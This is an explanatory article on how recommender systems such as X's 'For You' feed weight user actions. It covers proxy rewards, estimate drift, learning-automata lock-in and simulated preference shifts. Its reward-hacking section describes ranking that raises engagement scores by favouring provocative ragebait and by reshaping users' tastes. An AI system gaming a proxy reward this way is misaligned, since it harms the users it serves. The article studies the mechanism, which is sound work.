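# Reward hacking and preference drift in deployed recommender systems

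## How recommenders turn user actions into rewards and penalties

A recommender system is software that selects a few posts, videos, songs or products from a large stock to show each person, and puts them in order. Social media feeds, video sites, streaming services and online shops all depend on these systems.

Designers can't directly measure whether a post was worth someone's time, so they use actions they can count. They train a model to predict what a person will do with each item, such as like it, reply to it or report it. They also give each action a number, called the action weight, which is positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones. Items with the best balance of predicted rewards and penalties rank highest.

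People set these reward and penalty values, which stay fixed until someone changes them, even as the users and posts change and the prediction model learns. With fixed values, the system can misjudge a user it has little information about, and it can favour items that raise the score without benefiting the user.

### From a pool of candidates to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well-documented case because it released the code behind its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026 (ETV Bharat, *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker*, 2026). The release included the action weights. X withheld the systems that use Grok, a language model from its sister company xAI, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The company feared that spammers would study them, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked,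 filtered*.

When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform for posts that might suit the user. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the repository whose author worked with AI help, describes the remaining steps. A ranking model scores the candidates, and the top 50 go forward. A visibility check then drops some, such as posts labeled as spam, and 35 reach the screen. The step that inserts ads can then reorder the posts to place ads beside suitable content.

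Designers set numbers by hand at two points in a pipeline like this: in the ranking score, where the action weights sit, and in the record that the system keeps of each user's interests. The formula that raises or lowers the record after each piece of feedback is the update rule. A very simple one keeps a number between 0 and 1 for every topic and moves it part of the way toward the latest response:

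new record = old record + α × (response − old record)

Here α is a step size that the designer picks. Suppose α is 0.1 and a user's record for cooking is 0.50. A click on a recipe (response 1) raises the record to 0.55, and a tap on "not interested" (response 0) lowers it to 0.45. The designer also has to decide whether to count a recipe that the user scrolled past without tapping as a 0, ignore it, or choose something in between.

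X's current system is more elaborate. Its Phoenix model combines a learned, lasting representation of each user with that user's recent actions. Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that Phoenix inferred interests from the last 128 posts a user had engaged with. Training does most of the updating in such a design, but people still decide how much history the model receives.

### The weighted sum

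For a viewer *u* and a post *i*, the ranking score is

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*u*, *i*)

where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability that this viewer will take action *k* on this post, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that action. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour; the weights come from a configuration file. A few terms are quantities rather than probabilities. Each predicted second of viewing time, for example, had a weight of 0.004 in August, so that 125 seconds added as much as a certain like.

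Readers of the code agree on the main weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. Social Media Today relays the same figures from a Business Insider reporter. With invented but plausible probabilities for one viewer and one post, the sum looks like this:

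| Action | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.05 | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 5 | +0.050 |
| Copy link | 0.002 | 20 | +0.040 |
| Report | 0.0005 | −234 | −0.117 |
| Total | | | −0.002 |

A 1-in-2,000 chance of a report outweighs everything else in this post's total and makes it negative. X compresses all negative totals into a narrow range just above zero, which ranks those posts below every post with a non-negative total. This post therefore drops to the bottom of the viewer's list.

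This post is unusually likely to be reported, though. According to Antipov's summary of a comment by X's developers, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the report probability is a thousandth of the like probability, or 0.00005, the report term shrinks to about −0.012 and the total score is +0.103. For an ordinary post, the penalty therefore removes at most about a tenth of the positive score.

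The formula uses only the predicted chances that one viewer will act in certain ways, not the likes or reports a post has already collected. The same comment addresses a claim that overlooked this and spread within a day of the release: that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. The ratio applies to predictions within one viewer's score, where a rise of 0.001 in the chance of a report offsets a rise of 0.468 in the chance of a like. Social Media Today's phrase "points per action" also makes it easy to mistake these predictions for counts of actual likes and reports.

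Reports that people actually file affect ranking more slowly, as data from which the model learns to predict further reports, mainly for viewers who behave like those who reported. Antipov adds that X counts a negative action for ranking only if the user saw the post in the home feed, so a group that shares a link and mass-reports the post should gain little. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, noting that coordinated reports could still work through moderation systems outside the ranking formula.

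The rarity of reports also explains much of the weight's size, because a tiny probability needs a large multiplier to affect the order. An action weight therefore combines a judgement of the action's value with a correction for its frequency, and nobody can tell from −234 alone how much comes from each. If reports became ten times as common and the model learned this, the same weight would produce a penalty ten times as large, even though nobody had decided to increase it.

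After computing the sum, X applies more hand-set numbers. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author. It also multiplies the scores of an author's successive posts by 1, 0.625, 0.4375 and so on, down to a floor of 0.25, so that a prolific account cannot fill the feed. Another setting, which was 0.65 in August, balances the score against variety among neighbouring posts.

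### Which numbers people still set

Twitter had published weights once before, in the spring of 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it the first time a major social media platform had released its engagement formula. The formula was already a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, which he described as the standard design on most major platforms. Facebook's point system is of the same type. He also noticed that the formula was not in the code. Twitter stored the weights elsewhere because staff adjusted them often, so it had to publish them in a separate file.

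*Engagement Weight Calculator*, which takes its figures from Twitter's machine-learning repository, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. *X just open sourced its algorithm* puts the weight for reporting a post at about −369. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, values a reply at 27 retweets, which is double the later figure of 13.5 if a retweet counts as 1. Narayanan mentions that Twitter had already revised the file once by the time he wrote, which probably explains the difference.

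The main source for the months after August 2026 is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December thread by Mick, a commentator who reads each release with the help of an AI model. Nobody seems to have checked the thread independently.

| Action | Spring 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to a mutual follow's original post | – | 20 | 20 |
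| Copy link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Not interested | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 | −234 |

(A dash means that these accounts give no figure.)

Between 2023 and August 2026, the weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, and the weight of a report fell from about 738 times to 468. These ratios alone are not a reliable guide to how X's values changed, because the company replaced the prediction model in between, and a weight has an effect only through the probabilities it multiplies. *Engagement Weight Calculator* also cautions that the company can test other settings on some users or regions, so the documented 2023 weights may not apply to every user.

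The autumn changes to the weights are larger than they look. Using December's like weight in the worked example, with everything else unchanged, raises the total from −0.002 to about +0.008, which is enough to move the post out of the bottom band and back among the ordinary candidates. Mick presents the new "not interested" weight as a heavier penalty, which is true relative to replies and link copies. Relative to likes, the penalty has become lighter since August, because the like weight rose proportionally more and the ratio between the two fell from 86 to 79.

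Mick recorded that weight as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each increased its magnitude by exactly ten per cent. This looks like someone adjusting the weight and observing the effect, although the thread gives no reasons for the changes. A "fixed" weight on a live platform therefore stays constant only between adjustments like these.

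This seems to conflict with X's own description of the system. The README (introductory document) of xAI's *x algorithm*, as of May 2026, claims that the developers have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported the same claim at the first release in January. But the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale reported that the May code still contains an engineer-tuned weighted sum, with 22 weighted actions, which its author had assumed was gone.

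Both statements can be true, because features are inputs to the model and the action weights apply to its output. A feature might be the number of the user's friends who liked a post, or the post's age. Twitter's engineers used to design hundreds of features by hand. A transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) now works from the user's history of engagement instead. Better learning makes the estimate of *p* more accurate but doesn't determine what *w* should be. If anything, it makes the choice of *w* matter more, because a more accurate model will more reliably find the posts that a badly chosen weight favours.

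### Feedback, proxies and reward hacking

The probabilities come from feedback, which varies in how much it reveals about what users want. Explicit feedback is a deliberate statement of opinion, such as a rating, a survey answer or a tap on "not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers interest, such as a click, a skip or the time spent on a video. Facebook now collects both. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes a tool that lets users name topics and explain in their own words what they want more or less of, in addition to what the ranking already infers from likes, comments, viewing and "thousands of other signals".

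The line between explicit and implicit signals is not sharp. The README of X's *the algorithm*, the older Twitter code, lists likes and replies as explicit signals, and profile visits and clicks as implicit ones. A like expresses approval, but a reply, though also deliberate, may be thanks or abuse. If a system records only that someone replied, it can't tell which, so the reply is closer to a click as evidence of what that person wants.

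Feedback is usually sparse, meaning that only a small share of the items shown draws an informative response. At the probabilities in the worked example, 2,000 showings would produce about 100 likes, 20 replies, 4 copied links and one report. In almost all the other showings, the user scrolls past, which might mean they were bored, mildly pleased or interrupted.

Viewing time is a tempting signal because every showing of a post produces some. Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula apparently left it out. He expected that rewarding it would spread material people cannot help staring at, even if they would never endorse it. X has since added a weight on viewing seconds. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* also reports two new models that Musk announced in October 2026, one to better predict how long a person will look at a post and one to find posts that people read to the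 end.

The score a platform computes from any mix of feedback is a proxy reward. The system is built to increase this measurable quantity, which stands in for what its designers or users want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without advancing the intended goal, or while setting it back. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it also has a formal definition, and it does not imply intent. For example, a ranking that favours posts likely to get replies will favour provocative posts if provocation gets replies, even if nobody planned it.

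Something like this seems to have happened at X. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* points out that the 2023 formula gave every reply a weight of 13.5, whether it was friendly or hostile. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, later wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*. Bier was in a position to know, so his remark is good evidence that staff saw the mechanism. It is weak evidence of how large the effect was, because he was answering a critical study and announcing that the problem was over, and the quoted passage contains no measurements.

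Bier's remedy was another hand-set number, which he called a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. The published code actually adds 15 to the base weight of 5, making it four times as large, for original posts by people who follow the viewer and whom the viewer follows back. The assumption is that a reply to a friend is a better sign of a good post than a reply to a stranger. That may well be true, but friends also quarrel, and the formula still has no term for whether the viewer was glad to have seen the exchange.

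### Three things that "drift" can mean

So far we have assumed that users don't change. Over months, both users and the system's model of them change, and writers on recommenders often use one word for several of these changes.

Preference drift is change over time in what a user actually likes or believes, whatever the cause. For example, a woman who moves to a house with a garden might start to enjoy videos about pruning without any influence from her feed.

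Induced shift is the part of preference drift that the recommender caused. For example, a man with no interest in boxing becomes a fan after getting boxing clips every evening for three months. This is an induced shift because he would not have become a fan with a different feed.

Estimate drift occurs when the system's record of a user moves away from that user's actual preferences. For example, when a father lends his phone to his daughter, the record fills up with cartoons even though his own taste hasn't changed.

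Estimate drift, preference drift and induced shift look the same in a click log. In each, an account that used to respond to one sort of thing now responds to another. To find estimate drift, a researcher has to ask users what they like and compare their answers with the log. To find preference drift, the researcher has to question the same people repeatedly over time. Induced shift is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about what users would have liked if they had seen a different feed, so the researcher needs comparable people on another feed, preferably assigned at random. A study that gives convincing evidence of one of these can have no bearing on the others.

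They can also reinforce each other. Recommendations shape behaviour, which then shapes later recommendations, in a feedback loop. Suppose the boxing clips began with a single video that the man left running while he answered the door. The system recorded an interest in boxing that he didn't have, but three months of clips then gave him that interest.

How much of this a system can pursue as a strategy depends on its horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts rewards. A myopic system counts only the next response. X's weighted sum is nearly myopic because it adds up one viewer's predicted responses to one post. The weight of 4 on following the author is a partial exception, because a follow changes what Thunder supplies on later visits. Making a user easier to please next month does not raise a purely myopic ranking's score. The ranking can still change tastes as a side effect, because what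 people watch becomes the data for later predictions.

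## What fixed rewards and penalties do when feedback is sparse

Even if a user's tastes never change, the system's estimate of them can move steadily in the wrong direction. This estimate drift occurs when fixed rewards and penalties don't account for people responding to some kinds of item more readily than to others. Collecting more data doesn't correct it.

### One point for a like, minus one for a dislike

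Suppose a system keeps a running total for each topic, adding 1 when the user presses like and subtracting 1 when she presses dislike. She presses like on 5% of the items she enjoys and dislike on 0.5% of those she doesn't. These rates are invented, but negative feedback is often rarer than positive feedback, as with reports on the social network X.

This user enjoys one celebrity story in five. Over 1,000 showings, she enjoys 200 stories and presses like on 10 of them. She doesn't enjoy the other 800, but she presses dislike on only 4. The total for celebrity news rises by 6, or 0.006 per showing:

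(0.2 × 0.05 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.005 × 1) = 0.010 − 0.004 = +0.006

So the system shows more celebrity news to someone who dislikes four-fifths of it. After 1,000 showings, the total could easily be 2 or 10 instead of 6 by chance. After 10,000, it will be about 60, give or take 12, so observing the person for longer makes the wrong conclusion more secure.

In general, suppose the user enjoys a share *q* of a topic, presses like on a share *l* of what she enjoys and dislike on a share *d* of the rest, and each dislike costs *w* points. The average change per showing is then

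*ql* − (1 − *q*)*dw*

Like X's ranking score, this is a sum of weights times probabilities, but it uses the user's actual response rates instead of predictions. Perfect predictions would therefore not fix the problem.

The total for celebrity news falls only if the penalty exceeds 0.010/0.004 = 2.5. With a penalty just above 2.5, a topic that she enjoys 25% of the time would still gain. For totals to rise only for topics that she enjoys more than half the time, the penalty has to be 10, the ratio of her two response rates.

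A penalty of 10 fails for people with a different ratio. Suppose a man presses like on 5% of what he enjoys and dislike on 5% of what he doesn't. A topic then loses points unless he enjoys more than 91% of it, so his occasional dislikes would remove most of his favourite topics. The right penalty for him is 1, but with that penalty the woman would be shown every topic she enjoys more than 9% of the time.

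### Subtracting a little for silence

A designer might try to fix this by treating silence as mild disapproval and subtracting 0.02 whenever the user scrolls past without responding. This works for the woman in the example. Celebrity news now loses points, and the break-even point moves to topics she enjoys about 45% of the time.

It fails for a quieter user who presses like on only 1% of what she enjoys. Suppose she enjoys 60% of the cooking videos she sees. In 1,000 showings, she likes 6, dislikes 2, and gives no feedback on the other 992, each of which subtracts 0.02 points. Her total for cooking falls by about 16 points. The table shows the average change per showing for both users, with a dislike rate of 0.5% and a dislike penalty of 1 throughout.

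| Share of topic enjoyed | Likes 5%, silence ignored | Likes 5%, silence costs 0.02 | Likes 1%, silence ignored | Likes 1%, silence costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.006 | −0.014 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| 60% | +0.028 | +0.009 | +0.004 | −0.016 |
| 100% | +0.050 | +0.031 | +0.010 | −0.010 |

The quiet user loses even a topic that she enjoys every time she sees it. Her totals fall for all the topics the system shows her, though her favourites fall most slowly per showing. A topic that the system has never shown her stays at zero and soon outranks favourites it has shown her hundreds of times, so her feed keeps replacing topics she enjoys with unfamiliar ones.

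The silence penalty would have to be about 0.0017, a twelfth of the original, to give her the same 45% break-even point. No single penalty suits both women, and to set one for each user, the system would first have to distinguish quiet users from dissatisfied ones. Six likes in 1,000 showings could come from someone who enjoys 60% of a topic and presses like on 1% of what they enjoy, or from someone who enjoys 12% and presses like on 5% of it. Dislikes might help separate the two, but only if the system had a measure of how readily each person presses dislike.

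Users may also give no feedback for reasons unrelated to taste, such as an interruption. Lu and Yang (2016) note in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* that a user usually views less than 1% of a system's items, so most missing feedback is for items the user never saw.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Recommend from Sparse Data via Generative User Feedback*, describe the same ambiguity in the tables that researchers use to train recommenders. A 1 means that the user bought or clicked the item. Any other entry means that the item is irrelevant to the user or that its relevance is unknown. In their three standard datasets, recorded interactions fill 0.36%, 0.69% and 0.14% of the possible user–item pairs. These shares can't replace the invented 5% and 0.5%, which are rates per showing.

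### What the theory of learning automata predicts

*Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974) surveys work by psychologists and engineers on fixed rewards and penalties. In the survey, a learning automaton is a device that repeatedly picks one of several options at random, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its probability of picking each option. Each option has a fixed penalty probability, *c*, which isn't given to the device.

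Suppose a system shows either topic A or topic B, and *p* is its current probability of showing A. The linear schemes in the survey change *p* as follows, with step sizes *a* and *b* between 0 and 1.

| What happens | New value of *p* |
|---|---|
| A draws a reward | *p* + *a*(1 − *p*) |
| A draws a penalty | *p* − *bp* |
| B draws a reward | *p* − *ap* |
| B draws a penalty | *p* + *b*(1 − *p*) |

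The scheme is called symmetric linear reward-penalty if *a* and *b* are equal, and linear reward-inaction if *b* is zero, which means penalties change nothing. The two schemes behave very differently in the long run.

In the symmetric scheme, the average change in *p* simplifies to

*a*[*c*₂(1 − *p*) − *c*₁*p*]

where *c*₁ is A's penalty probability and *c*₂ is B's. Penalties for B push *p* up and penalties for A pull it down, and the two balance when

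*p* = *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If showing topic A draws a penalty 20% of the time and showing topic B draws one 40% of the time, *p* settles on average at 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The system therefore keeps showing B, the worse topic, about a third of the time, however long it runs. Its average penalty rate is about 0.27, which is better than the 0.30 from choosing at random but worse than the 0.20 from always showing A.

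Oommen and Thathachar (1985), in *Multiaction Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean*, give the result for any number of options. Each option's average share of the choices is proportional to 1/*c*, where *c* is its penalty probability. In their five-option example, the best option has a penalty probability of 0.2 and ends up with only about 40% of the choices. They note that the form of the limiting distribution is unknown when *a* and *b* differ.

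When feedback is sparse, the choice of what counts as a penalty largely determines the mix of recommendations. Suppose a user enjoys 80% of the items on topic A and 20% of those on topic B, and presses like on 5% of what she enjoys. If the system treats everything except a like as a penalty, the probability of a penalty is 0.96 for A and 0.99 for B. The formula then gives A a share of 0.99/1.95, or 51%, even though she enjoys A four times as often as B.

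If the system instead ignores silence, and she presses dislike on 0.5% of what she doesn't enjoy, the same calculation for small steps gives A about 97%. This looks much better, but dislikes are now so rare that the scheme is close to reward-inaction and has nearly the same weakness.

### How reward-inaction locks onto the worse option

Under reward-inaction, *p* always ends at 0 or 1. Once it reaches either value it can't leave, because the system never shows the other topic again and so never receives a reward for it. Kaelbling (1996) states in *Learning Automata* that the rule always converges on one action, but not always on the correct one.

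Suppose topic A is better than topic B, each starts with a 50% share, and the step size is 0.2. If B gets the first three rewards, A's share falls to 40%, then 32%, then 26%. Each drop makes the system less likely to show A, and A can recover only if it is shown. A's share shrinks so quickly during such a streak that the system has a positive probability of never showing A.

Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, proved this and put limits on the risk. If *x* is the better topic's starting share, *r* is the worse topic's probability of drawing a reward and *a* is the step size, the probability of ending on the worse topic is at least

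(1 − *x*)^(1/(*ra*))

For an even start, a reward probability of 0.6 and a very large step of 0.5, this is about 10%. They also found an upper limit, in which *s* is the better topic's reward probability:

2*sa* / [(*s* − *r*)(1 − *a*)²] × (1/*x* − 1)

With *s* = 0.8, *r* = 0.6 and an even start, the risk is at most 8.2% for a step of 0.01 and at most 0.8% for a step of 0.001. A designer can therefore make failure as rare as she likes, but only by using a smaller step, which slows learning. A lower starting share for the better topic raises both limits.

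Rarer rewards don't raise the risk if they become rarer for both topics by the same factor. The probabilities change only when a reward arrives, so each possible sequence of changes is as likely as before but takes longer. Sparse feedback does harm if it reduces one topic's rewards by a larger factor than the other's. People might enjoy long articles as much as jokes, for example, but rarely press like on them.

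Early papers missed this failure. According to Narendra and Thathachar, they reported that reward-inaction always finds the best option. They argued that the better option's expected probability keeps rising and can't exceed 1, so it must reach 1. But a rising quantity can level off below 1. If 92% of runs end at 1 and 8% end at 0, the expected probability approaches 0.92. *On ergodic two-armed bandits* (2009) dates the general convergence results to about thirty years after the rule's invention.

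The starting point has a lasting effect only in schemes that can lock onto one topic. Under the symmetric reward-penalty scheme, its effect eventually fades, because penalties for the favoured topic keep raising the probability of the other. If a recommender guesses a new user's starting point from her age or location, it would recover from a bad guess under reward-penalty but might never recover under reward-inaction.

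### Why a fixed step makes memory long for quiet users

The update rule introduced earlier, in which the record moves a fraction α of the way toward each new response, has a related trade-off. With α at 0.1, the latest response makes up 10% of the record, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. Replacing half of the old record takes about 7 responses at this setting and about 69 with α at 0.01.

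A large step makes the record noisy. If a user responds positively to a topic half the time, the record should be 0.5. It typically differs from this by about 0.11 when α is 0.1, and by about 0.035 when α is 0.01. A smaller step therefore makes the record steadier but slower to adapt. Narendra and Thathachar found the same conflict in learning automata, where changing the parameters to speed up learning almost always makes the system more likely to settle on a wrong option.

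This memory is measured in signals, so the number of days it covers depends on how often the user responds. Suppose two people each see ten cooking posts a day. One responds to 20% of them, giving two signals a day. With α at 0.1, half of her old record is gone in a little over three days. The other responds to 2%, or one post every five days, and losing half of his old record takes about a month. With α at 0.01, it takes five weeks for her and almost a year for him.

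A fixed-length history, such as the 128 posts that X's Phoenix model reportedly took as input, has the same property. It covers about three days for someone who engages with 40 posts a day, but more than a year for someone who engages with two a week.

Long memory matters most after an error. Suppose a father lends his phone to his daughter, and she presses like on ten cartoons in an afternoon. With α at 0.1, the record for cartoons rises from 0 to 0.65. The father never enjoys cartoons, but he presses dislike on only 0.5% of those he is shown, and each dislike lowers the record by a tenth of its value. Bringing the record below 0.1 takes 18 dislikes, or about 3,600 cartoons at that rate.

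If the system counted each silence as a response of 0, it would drop the cartoons after 18 showings. It would also drop any topic he enjoys without giving feedback, for the reason given above.

A step that shrinks over time removes the noise and can also remove the lock-in. Lamberton and colleagues proved that reward-inaction always ends on the better option if the step after *n* rounds is 1/(*n* + 1). A step that shrinks more slowly, such as one proportional to 1/√*n*, can still fail. However, a shrinking step makes the record less and less responsive, which is a problem when circumstances change. Ünsal's *Stochastic Learning Automata*, a thesis chapter on control systems, warns that a fixed strategy can lose its advantage over random choice in a changing environment. The same problem arises in models where users' tastes change.

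Sparse feedback also makes the guarantee nearly useless if the step shrinks with every showing. Suppose a user likes 3% of the posts on topic A and 2% of those on topic B. On the average path of this rule, the odds in favour of A grow roughly as *n* to the power of 0.01, where *n* is the number of showings and 0.01 is the difference between the two rates. After a billion showings, the odds have moved from 1:1 to about 1.2:1. If the step shrinks only when a like arrives, they reach roughly 10:1 after a thousand likes. A programmer could decide without much thought whether a showing without a like counts as a round, but that choice determines whether the system learns the user's preference in a practical amount of time.

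### How early luck becomes lasting exposure

A Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, helps explain why early feedback has so much influence. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process indefinitely. Lamberton and colleagues show that the urn is a special case of reward-inaction with a shrinking step, in which each option is rewarded every time it is chosen.

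For a recommender, the balls are points and the colours might be two equally good video channels, red and black. The system shows each channel in proportion to its points, and each click adds a point. If the viewer clicks on red first, red has two points to black's one, so the system shows it twice as often. Red's expected share from then on is two-thirds. Later clicks don't correct this on average, because red also gets twice as many chances to be clicked.

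The red share settles down, but at a value that differs from run to run. *Nonlinear Randomized Urn Models* (2013) explains that the final shares follow a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so one time in five, one channel ends up with more than 90% of the showings, although the two are equally good.

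Starting with ten balls of each colour makes extreme results much rarer, and the final share usually lies between about 30% and 70%. A designer can do the same by giving every new item some initial points, so that the first few clicks count for less. But a really good new item then takes longer to rise.

If only 1% of showings draw a click, the first ten clicks take about 1,000 showings to arrive. They influence the final shares as much as ten clicks in an hour would, so a stable ranking after 1,000 showings is poor evidence that the top item is better.

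In the urn model, exposure is exactly proportional to past clicks. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a two-item recommendation model in which designers can vary this relationship. If exposure grows less than proportionally with popularity, the items' shares of clicks even out. If it grows more than proportionally, one item eventually gets all the clicks. A ranked feed is probably closer to the second case, since a tiny lead in score can decide which item takes the last place on the screen.

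*Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (2018) studies options whose past successes attract more users who favour them. If this attraction grows more than proportionally with past successes, there is a positive probability that the best option collects only a limited number of rewards while a worse option's total grows without bound. This can happen even if the system keeps choosing among the options at random.

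*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a system that first selects a few items by popularity rank and then has the user choose among them. A feed similarly narrows thousands of candidates to a few dozen. The model can have several stable outcomes, and the most popular item in a stable outcome may not be the best one.

These mathematical results show what can happen under stated assumptions, but evidence that it does happen is harder to obtain. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, simulated the cycle and found that long use of recommendations can produce a few extremely popular items and narrow people's choices. Giving up some short-term accuracy in the simulations reduced this effect. They also report that popularity inequality in real systems changed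 over time in a way that supports the model. But inequality can also grow because of advertising or word of mouth, for example, so these measurements don't show how much the recommender contributed.

### Selective feedback and what corrections assume

Feedback is usually missing not at random, meaning that the chance of recording an opinion depends on the opinion itself. If the missing responses were a random sample, a system could estimate a user's tastes from the few responses it had, with more uncertainty but no systematic error.

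The distortion can be large. In the celebrity news example, the user enjoyed only 20% of the stories, but 71% of her explicit feedback was positive (10 likes and 4 dislikes). If she had rated a random 1.4% of the stories, the system would have received the same number of ratings, about 20% of them positive.

A standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each response by the probability of observing it. Each like then counts as 1/0.05 = 20 items she enjoyed, and each dislike as 1/0.005 = 200 items she didn't. The 10 likes represent 200 items and the 4 dislikes represent 800, which gives the correct share of enjoyed items, 20%.

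The correction works here only because the two response rates are known. If the system applies the same rates to the quiet user, whose 1,000 cooking videos drew 6 likes and 2 dislikes, it estimates that she enjoys 23% of them, when she actually enjoys 60%. Her rates can't be calculated from a log of likes and dislikes, because the calculation also requires the opinions of people who stayed silent. The designer has to get those opinions elsewhere, perhaps from a survey, and then assume that people who answer surveys resemble those who don't.

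Exposure is a second source of selection, because users can respond only to what the system shows them, and it shows them what it predicts they will like. A designer can correct for this by giving more weight to responses on items that the system was unlikely to show. This is more practical than correcting for silence, because the system can log how likely it was to show each item. But it requires some randomness in which items are shown. If a ranking always shows only the top 35 posts, weighting can't recover how the user would have responded to the 36th. Rarely shown items also make the result unstable, since one click on an item with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing counts as a thousand clicks.

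In *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, Krauth (2022) treats this feedback loop as a problem of cause and effect. He compares a correction based on causal inference with several alternatives, including no correction and weights that fall as an item's popularity rises. The popularity weights are based on the assumption that popularity is a good stand-in for the chance that a user saw an item. This assumption fails for a personalised feed that constantly shows a niche video to a few people. Krauth tested these methods in simulations, where a researcher can check predictions against randomly chosen user–item pairs. Platforms rarely have such a sample of real users' opinions.

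Without correction, retraining can compound the error. In what Lu and Yang call "Recurrent Deterioration," a model that keeps learning from responses to its own recommendations gets worse, and the pool of items it recommends shrinks. They attribute this mainly to a lack of negative examples and to changes in users' interests. They propose a method that plans over a sequence of recommendations and learns only from positive feedback.

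They tested it on archives of film and music ratings. Its average error on the film ratings was 0.8419, compared with 0.8423 for the best existing method, a gap too small to mean much. Archived ratings also can't show whether the remedy stops the deterioration, because they stay the same whatever the new model recommends.

A platform can break part of the cycle by filling a small share of the feed at random. Every item then has a known chance of appearing, which makes the correction for exposure valid, although users have to scroll past more items that don't interest them. Random selection doesn't make users rate more of what they see, however. The woman who dislikes most celebrity news still presses dislike on only one in 200 of the stories she doesn't enjoy, whether the system chose them for her or picked them at random.

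## Models and simulations in which users' preferences change

The woman in the earlier example kept disliking four-fifths of the celebrity stories, no matter how many the system showed her. Real users' tastes may be less stable, and the recommendations themselves may change them.

Researchers have studied changes in users' preferences mostly with equations and simulated users. In a simulation, they know what a user likes at every step and can rerun the same user with a different feed, so they can separate induced shifts from estimate drift exactly. But they first have to specify how a person reacts to what she sees, and the results depend heavily on those assumptions.

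### When interest feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item with a single number, μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. In the simplest version of their model, every showing changes it in the same way:

new μ = (1 + *k*)μ + *b*

Here *b* is a constant push, and *k* sets how strongly existing interest affects its own change. Interest stays constant at the balance point, −*b*/*k*. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest returns to this point from any start. If *k* is positive, interest moves away from it exponentially. If *k* is below −2, interest overshoots the balance point by more each time.

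Suppose the balance point is 0.5 and two users start at 0.51 and 0.49. With *k* at −0.1, both drift back to 0.5. With *k* at +0.1, their distance from 0.5 grows by a tenth with each showing, and after 50 showings they are at about 1.7 and −0.7. The two users started with nearly the same taste and now differ sharply, although they saw the same item the same number of times.

Because people's reactions vary, Jiang and colleagues also proved a result for random reactions. They assumed, roughly, that each showing of an item strengthens a strong interest or a strong dislike on average, and that no single showing has an unlimited effect. Under these assumptions, if the system never stops showing an item, the user's interest in it goes to plus or minus infinity. The result also holds on a bounded scale, where interest moves to one end.

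Their simulation uses a rule of this kind. The user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Each click raises μ by a small step, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. A user who starts at μ = 0.5 initially clicks 62% of the time. With a step of 0.01, the average path reaches μ = 3, where she clicks 95% of the time, after about 430 showings.

Each run had 100 items, of which the system showed five per round for 5,000 rounds. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders:

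- One picked items at random.
- One knew the user's current interests exactly and showed her the top five.
- One knew how much each item's interest would grow with clicks, and showed the fastest growers.
- Two were bandit algorithms, which learn from clicks while still trying items they know little about.

The recommender that picked the items in which the user's interest grew fastest changed her interests most quickly, by a wide margin. The one that knew her current interests came next, then the two bandits. Random recommendations also changed her interests, but most slowly. With every recommender except the random one, both her strongest interests and her feed soon narrowed to five items.

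The paper's claim that interest in every item runs away is too strong. The simulation drew each item's step from the range −0.01 to +0.01. If the step is negative, a click lowers interest and a missing click raises it, so interest returns to zero. Interest can run away only for items with a positive step, which are about half of them.

Adding a little random error to the recommender that knew the user's interests made those interests change faster, because the errors occasionally brought up items in which her interest had more room to grow than in her existing favourites. Only larger errors slowed the change. A platform that adds a little randomness to weaken a feedback loop could therefore strengthen it.

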